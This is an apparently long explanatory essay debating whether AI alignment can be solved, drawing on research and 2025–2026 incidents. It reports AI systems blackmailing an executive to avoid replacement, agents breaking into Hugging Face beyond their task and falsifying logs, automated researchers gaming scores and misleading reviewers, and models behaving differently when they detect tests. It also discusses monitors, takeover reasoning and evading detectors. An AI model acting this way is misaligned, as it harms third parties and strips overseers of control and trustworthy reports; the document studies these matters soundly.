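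Cleaning up afterwards would also be harder, because a misaligned AI might try to stop people from removing it. In *Video and transcript of presentation on existential risk*, Carlsmith points out that a crashed plane just sits there and that nuclear contamination doesn't resist being removed.

Pessimists think all this would hold even if AI improved gradually, because a small change in ability can cause a large change in behaviour. Suppose an AI with bad goals would gain G from a successful takeover and lose L from a failed one, and that its chance of success is p. It does better by trying when

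p × G > (1 − p) × L

If G and L are equal, it should wait until p passes one half. Models with chances of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% would all behave perfectly. The next, at just over 50%, would not, though it was only slightly more capable. Each earlier release would have made the developers more confident without giving them any information about the model that misbehaved.

Real systems may not wait that long. A model that expects its developers to replace it soon has little to lose, so it might act even when its chances of success are poor. Others would misjudge their chances. Failed attempts of this kind would warn people while mistakes still did little damage. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 acted while people could still stop them.

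Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left his job in AI safety because he thinks current methods will be enough, rejects the premise. He argues that people can fail at alignment many times and learn from their mistakes, because no new model will gain a decisive advantage. Each model requires a huge investment and improves fairly slowly during training, and progress from model to model has so far been very smooth. Anyone defending against a rogue model would therefore have tools nearly as good as the model. Leike similarly says developers can improve their safeguards step by step as the models improve.

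This is a strong reply to the fear that one machine will leap ahead of everyone. It is less convincing if the danger comes from many systems at once. Older models can keep a new one in check only if they don't share its faults, and a company tends to train its models in similar ways.

Progress could also be smooth and still too fast to learn from. Christiano thinks AI could make ten years of progress in one. At that pace, if developers took three months to find and fix the cause of a failure, models would meanwhile advance as much as they used to in two and a half years, and the fix might no longer work. Nearly all mistakes also have to be survivable. If each of ten serious failures had a 5% chance of being irreversible, the chance of getting through all ten would be only about 60%.

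People also can't learn from a mistake they never notice. Hubinger therefore thinks they would get only one try even without a takeover or a sudden jump, a problem he calls "one-shotting alignment". Once people can no longer tell whether a model is aligned, they need a training process that they have good reason to trust in advance. He would test the process on model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately make misaligned so that they know what a good test should find. Under Carlsmith's plan, developers would also start where an AI could do no great harm. They would get it to follow instructions there, then study how its behaviour carries over to new situations until they can be confident about the dangerous ones. If either approach works, people would still have only one try, but they would be much more likely to succeed.

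### 4. Developers explain the warnings away

Warnings help only if someone acts on them, and in 2022 Yudkowsky described how a company might fail to do so. In his scenario, a researcher who studies the insides of models reports that the newest system, still in training, might be planning to deceive its operators. The managers ask what to do, but nobody knows, because detecting such a plan does not show how to build a system without one. They carry on because the evidence is uncertain, rival projects are close behind, and nothing would help anyway if the most pessimistic theories are right. Before long, the warning signal disappears. Yudkowsky added that if the leading companies did stop, a less careful one would destroy the world perhaps a year later.

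The managers in this story need not be foolish or dishonest. Suppose one model in 20 is planning something, and a detector flags 90% of those models and 10% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 models, it would flag 45 dangerous ones and 95 harmless ones. A manager could truthfully say that any given alarm was probably false, but about one in three would be real, and a one-in-three chance of catastrophe is a strong reason to stop. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, wrote in *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity* that real warnings could easily be "confusing and ambiguous", and that they would come when companies had strong incentives to release powerful systems quickly.

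If developers keep training a model until a detector stops flagging a plan, they may have removed the plan, or they may have taught the model to plan in a way the detector misses. Punishing a model for cheating creates the same problem. The commenter on Hubinger's post is more hopeful and considers training against such detectors an especially exciting line of research.

Stopping also has risks that a responsible manager must take seriously. Christiano fears that if a company held back a dangerous model, someone could steal it, because security at the leading laboratories is too weak. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he also sees risks in not using AI while other companies and countries do. Such good reasons make it easier for a company to continue when it should stop.

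Unlike the warning in Yudkowsky's scenario, the Hugging Face break-in was not ignored. OpenAI investigated it, and MeteoWeb mentions two independent reviews. But the break-in was hard to ignore because the agents had attacked another company. It is therefore weak evidence of how developers would respond to an uncertain sign of danger in a model's internals before the model had harmed anyone.

People could make this premise false more directly than the other three. A government could require a company to stop after certain warnings, and could hold its rivals to the same rule. MIRI itself says a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert catastrophe.

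### Very hard, impossible or too slow

Someone could accept all four premises and still believe that alignment has a solution. The claim that people won't solve it can mean that the problem is very hard, that it is impossible in principle, or that people could solve it but not before it is needed.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that solving alignment is impossible. In *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024), he claims that people cannot fully predict, understand or verify a system smarter than themselves, and therefore cannot keep it under control indefinitely. One of his arguments is that no AI can comply with the paradoxical order to disobey. This proves that no system can follow every possible order, but a safe system would not have to.

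Yampolskiy's argument about time is more serious. A superintelligence would make an enormous number of decisions, and even a small constant risk makes disaster almost certain in the long run. At 1% a year, the chance of getting through 500 years is below 1%. But the argument holds only if the risk stays roughly constant. If it started at 1% and halved every year, the total risk for all time would be less than 2%. To show that control is impossible, Yampolskiy would also have to show that nobody could keep reducing the risk.

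Rice's theorem, an impossibility result in computer science from 1953, shows that no general method can decide for every possible program whether it will behave in a given way. Engineers get around this by writing a particular program so that they can prove what they need to know about it. Nobody can yet do this for a large AI model, but the theorem doesn't rule it out.

Experiments on current models cannot settle whether controlling superintelligence is impossible. Whether these models cheat or behave well, future ones may act differently. Even if Yampolskiy is right that perfect, permanent control is impossible, Carlsmith's standard for solving the alignment problem does not require such control.

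The Stanford study and Hacker Opus suggest that, with today's methods, rewards can easily produce deception and cheating, but also that researchers can create these faults on purpose and measure how far they spread. There is much less evidence about how hard it would be to align systems smarter than people. Not all leading pessimists rest their case on extreme technical difficulty. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares called it "flatly false" that this was why he was pessimistic. He worried that almost nobody was working on the problems he considered central, such as how to aim a powerful AI at any chosen goal.

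The news of autumn 2026 was mostly about timing. In September, Christiano put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). In November, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than 1%. He may not have meant exactly the same event both times. But he had changed his mind about how fast AI could advance because of the two recent developments he singled out, AI's results in mathematics and computer science and METR's findings at Anthropic.

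How hard people try matters as well as how long they have. Stuart Russell, a professor of AI, thinks that safe AI is possible but that companies won't build it without regulation. He says they would need to make their systems "millions of times safer" to match the level of risk people accept from nuclear reactors. Greenblatt has written that international coordination and heavy investment in safety could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7%.

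A new theory might help where more effort on current methods would not. Christiano leads the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit working on a theoretical backup plan in case those methods fail completely. He puts the plan's chance of success closer to 10% than to 50%.

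## Why do others think it can be solved?

Optimists point out that developers have a starting point, because today's models absorb human values from human writing before anyone trains them to behave. Models also improve in steps, so developers can correct the faults of one before they build the next. And people may never have to align a superintelligence themselves if they can build an automated alignment researcher and let it align its successor.

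The arguments about human writing and gradual improvement mostly support optimism about AI up to roughly the human level. Only the plan for an automated researcher is meant to address AI beyond that level, so critics direct most of their objections at it.

### Models learn human values from text

According to Transformer, leading AI researchers were still debating in 2019 whether anyone could ever get AI to understand human values. The dominant method then was reinforcement learning in simulated worlds. AlphaGo Zero, for example, mastered the board game Go by playing millions of games against itself. It learned nothing about people in the process, and nobody knew how to teach such a system what kindness was.

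Language models are first trained to predict vast amounts of human writing, which is full of promises, excuses and complaints about other people's behaviour. This teaches them how people use words such as "helpful" and "harmful". Developers can then give a model written principles and expect it to understand them, as Anthropic does with the document it calls Claude's constitution.

Some researchers became confident early. In an October 2023 debate, which Liron Shapira published as *AI Alignment Is Solved?!*, the researcher Quintin Pope said he thought alignment "has been basically solved". Shapira replied that someone surveying the Earth a million years ago would have seen fish that swam well and beavers that built good dams, but no sign that any species would ever go to the moon.

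A model could also understand values without acting on them, just as a fraudster needs to understand honesty well. The argument therefore works only if training easily turns a model's understanding into its motives. In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, Garriga-Alonso claims that it does. He thinks models learn what is good and bad from text, and that a little more training pushes them towards the good, where they tend to stay.

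Part of Garriga-Alonso's evidence is that it is hard to make a model dishonest just by prompting it. In one experiment, the safety organisation Apollo had a ChatGPT-powered agent trade shares for a simulated firm. One colleague told the agent about an unannounced merger and mentioned the risk of insider trading, while another said everyone was counting on the agent. It bought 2,000 shares. Garriga-Alonso thinks it took the messages as a hint from people who wanted the trade but didn't want to ask for it. When the instructions strongly discouraged such behaviour, it almost disappeared, and when they strongly encouraged it, the agent misbehaved nearly every time. This is good evidence that the model was trying to do what it thought its users wanted, but it is less reassuring about the model's character, because a hint was enough to make it break the law.

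He also cites an experiment by Cundy and Gleave (2025) that bears on the pessimists' fear that training a model against a detector will only teach it to hide. They built a lie detector that reads a model's internal activity, then used it to reward honesty in training. Lies fell from 25% to 5%, and the detector kept working even though they never updated it. Garriga-Alonso finds it hard to believe the problem could be so easy. The experiment used one kind of staged situation, so it shows that training against a detector can work, but not whether it would work on a model much better at hiding.

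Other evidence he cites is mixed. The research organisation FAR.AI studied jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training, and found that without explicit safety training, larger models were not consistently harder to trick. Human writing also contains plenty of spite and ambition as well as kindness. Amodei accepts that models take on humanlike motives from text, but he describes the range of those motives as vast.

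Garriga-Alonso thinks the biggest objection to his view is that today's models behave well only because they are too weak to take over. He replies that they are also too weak to hide their plans. Developers can read the reasoning that models write down, and when he wrote, in late 2025, nobody had seen one scheming to take over the world. If models were already waiting for their chance, some of their written reasoning should have shown it. But his reply does little to rule out motives that later training might create, such as the lasting goals Hubinger expects from training on long tasks.

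Even Hubinger thinks highly of some current models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he finds it a close call whether he would choose what Claude 3 Opus or an average person would want if they knew more and thought for longer. Garriga-Alonso now limits his claim. His page at MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers (*Adrià Garriga-Alonso*), calls alignment solved for "models in the current paradigm". It adds that people will have to forecast what later systems are like in order to align them. Human writing records how people treat others who are about as clever as they are, so a model can learn little from it about how to act with far more power than everyone else. The more a model's abilities come from reinforcement learning, the less its training on human writing can guarantee good behaviour.

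### Developers can correct one model before they build the next

In early 2025, Leike was nervous enough to write a memo inside Anthropic. Companies were greatly expanding their use of reinforcement learning, and the first models this produced behaved badly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tampered with programming tests, and OpenAI's o3 lied a lot. This looked like the start of what pessimists had predicted.

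Leike says in *Alignment is not solved* that the memo didn't age well, because simple fixes worked. In staged tests, many models had been willing to blackmail people to avoid being replaced. Anthropic added examples of good behaviour, new practice situations and AI-generated data for the system that assigns rewards, and its later models almost entirely stopped. Developers fixed the problem in the next model before it had done serious harm.

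Leike acknowledges that if a little extra training can make a model behave much better, it can also make the model malicious. He thinks an equally capable but evil version of Claude would be fairly easy to produce.

Whether step-by-step correction could continue past the human level depends on the faults that each repair misses. Suppose, for illustration, that each model inherits k times the faults of the model before it and adds one unit of new ones:

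faults in the next model = k × faults in this model + 1

If k is 0.5, the total never rises above two units, however many models follow, but if k is 1.2, it reaches about 26 units after ten models and keeps growing. Garriga-Alonso in effect believes that k is below 1, because he expects an aligned model to help supervise its successor and the successor to settle easily into good behaviour. Pessimists expect k to rise above 1 once each model is harder to check than the last. All the evidence so far comes from models whose faults people could see, and people did much of the correcting, so it supports optimism about the next few models more than about superintelligence.

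### How an AI researcher could align its successor

Leike was pursuing an earlier version of this plan in July 2023, when he and Ilya Sutskever launched a team at OpenAI to solve alignment for superintelligence within four years. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) explains that they meant to build a trustworthy AI researcher of about human level and use it to solve the rest of the problem. The team's deadline falls in mid-2027, around when Todd's extrapolation has Claude leading Anthropic's research. Leike told 80,000 Hours in 2023 that he was optimistic because judging work is easier than producing it in many areas, including alignment research.

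The version he published in January 2026 rests on the same idea and requires a model that people trust more than themselves to do alignment research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), written by four people then working at the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes how a plan of this kind would proceed.

1. Developers confirm that their present research agent is not scheming, which means secretly pursuing a goal of its own.
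2. The agent and human researchers look for ways to align a slightly more capable successor, and collect evidence on whether those methods work.
3. They combine the evidence into an estimate of the chance that the successor is not scheming.
4. If the estimate is good enough, the successor joins the research staff, and the process begins again with AI doing more of the work.

Claude was already doing much of the routine research on Leike's team by January 2026. It wrote almost all the code and could carry out most standard procedures by itself, such as running evaluations or training a model on examples. It did most of the reading of transcripts, the records of what models had done, and tested other models for signs of misalignment. Since early 2025, Claude models had been able to pass the interview in which the team asks job candidates to propose research ideas.

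The productivity gain from AI tools was still modest. In an informal poll, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10% to 25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. A manager who would rather have 75 people with the tools than 100 without them must think the tools make each person at least a third more productive.

AI has taken on more work since then. In August 2026, Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's work on developing models, up from almost none in February, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude starts building its own successor as AI safety debate intensifies* (2026). "Leading" means it can do most of a task from a general instruction, with people supervising. These figures cover all of Anthropic's model research, and Claude's share of alignment research may be lower.

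About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic that month. If each were as good as a full-time alignment researcher, which none of them is yet, they would do 30,000 person-years of work in a year, more than the highest estimate of all AI safety work so far. A problem that took as much work as Apollo, 3.3 million person-years, would still take them 110 years, but a million such agents could finish it in a little over three years. Automated researchers could therefore make a problem of that size manageable, but they would help less with one that depends on an idea nobody has had.

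Agents improve fastest at work that a computer can score, so Leike's plan relies on areas of alignment research where people have found a way to measure progress.

| Area of research | What researchers try to do | How they measure progress |
|---|---|---|
| Scalable oversight | Help people check work they could not check alone | Performance gap recovered |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | Train a strong model using a weaker supervisor's answers | Performance gap recovered |
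| Unsupervised elicitation | Get a model to use what it knows without answers from people | Performance gap recovered |
| Alignment of released models | Make the models people use behave well | Automated auditing |
| Control | Limit the harm a model could do even if it were misaligned | Automated attacks on the safeguards |

Performance gap recovered, or PGR, shows how much of a strong model's ability a weak supervisor can bring out. Let w be the weak supervisor's score on a task, s the score of a strong model trained on correct answers, and t the score of the same strong model trained only on the weak supervisor's answers. Then

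PGR = (t − w) / (s − w)

Suppose the weak supervisor scores 60%, and the strong model scores 90% when trained on correct answers and 81% when trained on the supervisor's answers. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is then 21/30, or 70%. But researchers can calculate PGR only on tasks where somebody knows the correct answers, and nobody would know them for the most important tasks given to a superintelligence.

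In automated auditing, one AI agent stages a situation, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to make the model misbehave. Another AI system grades the result. Leike calls this the best measure of alignment available, though a very imperfect one. Where no measure exists, he suggests writing a marking scheme, letting AI researchers work towards a high mark, and revising the scheme whenever they find a way to cheat.

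### Work that is hard to grade

Researchers call checking a mathematical proof a crisp task, because the proof is right or wrong and experts can agree on which. Deciding what a set of experiments implies is a fuzzy task, because it has no clear standard and good researchers may disagree. People judge some fuzzy tasks reliably, such as whether a photograph contains a bus. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks that people systematically misjudge, because a model trained on human approval will learn the same mistakes.

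Leike concedes that his colleagues spent a good part of 2025 on hard fuzzy tasks and made little progress. They don't really know why, but their best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which they have graded examples don't benefit from step-by-step reasoning, so methods that help a model reason don't improve the results. If they are right, the examples may be part of the problem, and better ones might help.

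He thinks the plan could work even without a breakthrough. The ability he most expects AI to lack is research taste, the judgement about which questions and ideas are worth pursuing. Developers could train models on examples of it. Or they could make up for its absence by letting models try many ideas that an experienced researcher would skip, then having models replicate the most interesting findings many times. If AI still lacked taste, people could make these decisions themselves, because doing so takes up only a very small part of their time.

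If that part were 5%, automating everything else could make a team up to 20 times as fast. But people would then spend all their time making decisions, each based on far more work than they could read. According to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*, some already feel that human review is becoming a bottleneck. AI can help with review too. In a test on past failures of Anthropic's website, an automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs that got past the company's engineers and caused the failures.

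The same HotHardware report describes uneven progress. On a test of speeding up code, Anthropic's best result rose from about 3 times faster in May 2025 to about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster. Claude was still much worse at choosing goals.

Trying many ideas doesn't remove the need for judgement, because someone has to decide which findings matter. A commenter on *Alignment is not solved* adds that all research involves fuzzy judgements, even writing code. Whoever runs an experiment decides what to plot and which patterns to mention, and it isn't practical to check every such choice. Each round of the plan also ends with an unavoidable fuzzy judgement about whether the next model is safe enough to use.

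### When copies share a mistake

Science can work even when some scientists have poor judgement. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, and abandoned the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905. Fields recover from such errors because different groups make different mistakes and criticise each other's work. The commenter on Leike's post argues that this protection weakens when one model, or a few closely related ones, does most of the research.

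The objection applies to Leike's idea of replicating a result many times. Suppose a model misjudges one result in ten. If its copies erred independently, the chance of five of them all misjudging the same result would be one in 100,000. If they all make the same errors, the chance is still one in ten, however many copies there are.

Evidence can mislead in the same way even when every study is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest the next model is not scheming, but all depend on the same theory of how models behave. To use invented numbers, suppose someone starts with a 50% chance of scheming, and each result is twice as likely from a safe model as from a scheming one. Ten independent results would reduce the chance of scheming to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is false, in which case a scheming model would pass all ten tests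 as easily as a safe one. The chance of scheming is then about 9%, and more papers based on the same theory would hardly lower it.

Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that people share biases too, so they have to show that AI research would be worse. Their strongest reason is that developers train models to produce work that reviewers approve of, which leaves mainly the errors that reviewers miss. Models also make mistakes that people would not think to look for. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Agents can also produce more research than anyone can review carefully, and their later arguments may use ideas that no person can follow.

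The resulting failure would be harder to deal with than a failure to find any solution. Researchers can refuse to use the next model if they know they have not aligned it, but they will use it with confidence if the evidence looks strong and contains an error nobody has noticed. A single false conclusion that a powerful model is safe could be catastrophic, whereas physicists could believe in the aether for decades without endangering anyone.

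Bowkis and colleagues don't want to abandon automated research, and they suggest ways to find out how serious the problem is. One team could have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and another team could try to find them with AI help. Researchers could also give agents the notes from a finished project too recent to be in their training data, and see whether they reach the right conclusion. To reduce the amount of evidence people have to review, agents could design a few new experiments that capture what a large body of research has found, and people could check those carefully.

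A developer could also ask another company's models to check the work. This would help to the extent that those models learned from different data in different ways, but companies across the industry use much of the same data and many of the same methods. For an AI that does research at about human level, these precautions might be enough, because people could still find a shared error themselves. Beyond that level, none of the tests could include the errors that matter most, which no person would recognise even after seeing the answer.

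### The time between one model and the next

Leike admits that recursive self-improvement might leave people little time to work out how to align superintelligence.

Faster progress would make his plan harder to carry out. If developers released new models as often as before, each would be further ahead of the model that had to help align it. If they kept the gaps between models small, they would have less time to work on each one. Suppose a developer builds a new model every six months and needs four months to assess it. If progress doubled in speed and the gaps stayed the same size, a new model would arrive every three months, before the developer had finished assessing the last one.

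Anthropic now enforces a pause at this point. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a newly trained model that advances the frontier may not work on future models for 14 days. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. Anthropic's rule exempts safety work, so a new model can help with alignment before it helps with anything else, as Leike's plan requires. But the exemption also lets a model that people have hardly studied begin at once on the research they will use to judge its successors, where a hidden fault could do the most damage.

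Amodei himself is cautious about the later stages of such a plan. Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism* quotes a statement in which he calls AI an incredibly valuable tool for alignment research but warns that "we may not be able to trust the work of the AI system". He also says that Anthropic does not expect it to be safe for Claude to build one frontier model after another without meaningful human supervision or understanding. Yet The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* reports that the company said in the documents for its stock-market debut that each new Claude directly accelerates the development of the next. If people have to understand every step, the process can go no faster than they can, so a company that insists on this will be slower than one that does not.

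### Christiano's odds

Christiano distinguishes the next few generations of models from superintelligence more sharply than most optimists do. He thinks better graders and fixes for cheating will help with those models. But *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) reports that he gives no single current approach a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence.

This leaves room for several approaches to succeed together. If three methods each had a 40% chance of working and failed for unrelated reasons, the chance of at least one working would be 78%. If they all failed in the same circumstances, it would be only 40%. The second case may be closer to the truth, because many current methods work only if people, or AI systems that people trust, can recognise good work. Methods that would still work without this ability are therefore worth more than their individual odds suggest.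 Interpretability, in which Hubinger puts his hope, might be one.

Christiano, much like Leike, hopes that AI systems will work out how to control superintelligence while AI is rapidly improving itself. They differ most on how much confidence existing methods justify. Leike sees steady improvements to today's models leading to an automated researcher that people can trust. Christiano (2026) called the available fixes "promising but partial" in his first Hinton Lecture (*One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*) and said developers may need to slow down or stop.

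## What do today's models show?

Leike is confident largely because Anthropic's models behaved much better in tests during 2025. Christiano is alarmed partly by what OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. Both are real evidence about models whose work people can still read, and the dispute is over how much either should change expectations of later models.

### Scores from automated auditing

Leike relies mainly on automated auditing, the staged emergencies in which one model tries to make another misbehave and a third grades the result. *Alignment is not solved* reports that, by this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) was much better aligned than Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 (May), and that Opus 4.5 (November) did better still. OpenAI's and Google's models improved at around the same time, and GPT-5.2 scored about as well as Opus 4.5, so the gains did not depend on something only Anthropic knew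 how to do. Anthropic called Opus 4.5 "broadly well-aligned" in its system card, the report that accompanies a new model.

The grades are only as good as the model that gives them, which may share the blind spots of the model under test.

### The blackmail experiment

The most famous staged emergency comes from an experiment on "agentic misalignment" that Anthropic published in June 2025. Researchers gave a model control of a fictional company's email account. The model could learn from the emails that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and that he was having an affair. The researchers deliberately left it few ways to save itself other than blackmail. They tested 16 models from several developers, and in the main version of the experiment, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs. Anthropic said it knew of no case of a model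 doing this in real use.

After Anthropic added training aimed at the problem, the rate fell to "essentially 0" with Sonnet 4.5 and had stayed there when Leike wrote in January 2026. This is strong evidence that developers can remove a serious fault once they have found it, but weaker evidence about faults nobody has tested for, because the new training covered the same general kind of situation as the test.

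Finding no cases of a behavior in testing also doesn't rule out a low rate of it. If a model never resorts to blackmail in 1,000 independent runs, the true rate in such situations could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. That rate would hardly matter for a single assistant, but a company running 30,000 agents, each of which met one such situation a month, could expect up to 90 cases of blackmail a month.

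### Automated researchers and ten known faults

If simple training can fix a known fault, AI might be able to design that training. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested this on ten faults, including deception, flattery, power seeking, and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, and applied it to a small model for about half an hour on one processor. It then posted the result for the other agents to build on.

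The researchers made it hard to do well by cheating. Agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, see the test questions, or keep a method that made the small model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. For each safety test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

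The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five tests, so a method scored zero unless it helped on every test. For example, shares of 80%, 80% and 0% have an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of zero.

The best method for each fault also worked on a test the agents had never seen. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large and reduced nearly all the faults in automated audits. Improving on only one test did not produce results that generalised.

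The study also compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for two and a half years on average. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and together they submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the people closed 20%.

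Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people had to submit an idea without testing it, while the agents could run experiments and adjust to the results. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, and the best of many noisy scores is usually inflated by luck. If 150 methods were equally good and random error had a standard deviation of three points, the top score would be about eight points too high. Luck on that scale would not explain the gap on deception, but the agents' chance to experiment might.

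The comparison does show that agents can search through promising methods quickly and cheaply, at about $4 an hour compared with the $150 an hour the researchers paid people. The agents did about equally well in the 30 runs that started from a human idea and the 30 that did not. But people had already chosen the ten faults, built or selected the tests and decided what counted as success, which is much of the intellectual work in alignment research.

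One smaller experiment comes closer to what Leike's plan requires. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and some 2,400 training examples, that version scored 65% on an audit of the ten faults, against 72% for the released model. The early version had already received some alignment training, though, and the audit didn't cover any other faults.

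A few of the automated researchers cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), mostly because agents had resubmitted the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. Eight tried to mislead the reviewer that approved their plans. None of the flagged attempts became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

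### What happened at Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face began with a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. On 8 July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on the exercises and meant each to work alone. One agent, stuck on an exercise that turned out to be impossible, left a request for help where others could find it. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were exchanging messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 had sent over 70,000 messages and files, and some 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The agents took control of parts of the company's systems and obtained a limited amount of private data. In the following days, other agents gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

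The agents were trying to get a better score. Most had already cheated to find the answers they needed, but they expected the scoring program to check how they had found them too. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face, another company, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version didn't check how answers were found, so the break-in served no purpose. The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and falsified small parts of about 7% of the records METR evaluated.

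OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces much of this to training. In one of the training runs for the model that led the attack, complex cheating became more common, and training then reinforced it. The agents also rarely gave up. The 898 exercises included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the exercises the agents discussed on their message board.

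Some of the agents read about the attack, judged it unethical and left. One hesitated because nobody had authorised it to harm a real company, then carried on after another agent messaged it to go ahead. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical report told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. The agent may not have meant to break anything, but METR found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their task.

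OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such signs. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage, and the security team's repairs happened to wipe the agents' message board. But the people in charge of the response did not know how important the board was, so the tests resumed and the agents built another.

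In this case, the warning didn't reach the people who needed it, whereas pessimists had been concerned that a company would explain away an ambiguous warning. Failing to pass on a warning is an ordinary fault that clearer rules can partly correct. OpenAI has since adopted such rules, and for the most severe alerts it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

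The tests also ran without many of the usual safeguards. When OpenAI later repeated the exercises with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT, the tendency to break into other systems fell by a factor of more than 100. It says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Both findings come from OpenAI. The company improved the monitors after studying this incident, so they may work less well in the next one.

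METR's investigation was independent, but it had limits. Two METR employees and Greenblatt spent only six days at OpenAI. OpenAI could redact non-public information, although the investigators noted where that affected their conclusions. The investigators had over a thousand very long records, too many to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

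The incident exposes a weakness in safety scores that average over many separate runs. Suppose only one agent in 10,000 would start such a message board. An audit of 1,000 runs would probably miss that agent's behavior, but among 30,000 agents there is a 95% chance that at least one would start one, and the others would only have to be willing to join in.

Less serious cases have continued. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website and getting around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the real-world impact was minimal and that the behaviour was much less severe than in the security incidents it had reported in July and September.

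### Reasoning that is harder to read

Developers rely heavily on the reasoning that models write down before they act. Another model reads this text and flags signs of cheating or deception. After the break-in, OpenAI required such monitoring whenever a model in the class of GPT-6 Astra, its next flagship, used tools. But OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor.

Even a modest loss can matter a great deal, because a monitor that went from catching 95% of dangerous actions to catching 80% would miss four times as many. The finding also weakens Garriga-Alonso's argument that models waiting for a chance to take over would reveal their plans in their written reasoning. If that reasoning reveals less, finding no plot in it is weaker evidence that none exists. This doesn't mean that Astra is hiding one, since a model's reasoning can become harder to follow for innocent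 reasons.

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic sums up its evidence by rating the risk that a misaligned model will cause catastrophic harm. In July 2026, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 cited a rating of very low for an equally capable earlier model and found no new cause for concern. Anthropic's fuller wording, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 5*, was "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview". By 22 September, the system card for Opus 5.5 rated the risk "low".

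Opus 5.5 did not cause the change. The September card says the risk "remains" low and refers to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. That report bases its case on eight claims. The first is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. A more capable model weakens this claim, so the risk rating can get worse even if the model behaves as well as the last one.

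This happened again with Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. Its covert capabilities were stronger, which weakened the first claim and parts of two others, but Anthropic kept the rating at low because it thought the conclusions had more support than they needed. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz tentatively agrees with the rating but worries about the method, because a company that assesses only what has changed since the last model can dismiss each small step. If each of ten releases removed a barely noticeable 5% of an argument's remaining strength, the argument would lose 40% of its strength in total. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR also questioned the risk report's methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

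### Models that recognise a test

All the favourable results come from tests, and models increasingly notice when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test will behave worse outside tests than its results suggest.

The blackmail experiment gave an early sign that models may behave differently when they conclude they are being tested. In one version, researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. It used blackmail in 55% of runs where it concluded the situation was real and 6.5% of runs where it concluded it was being tested.

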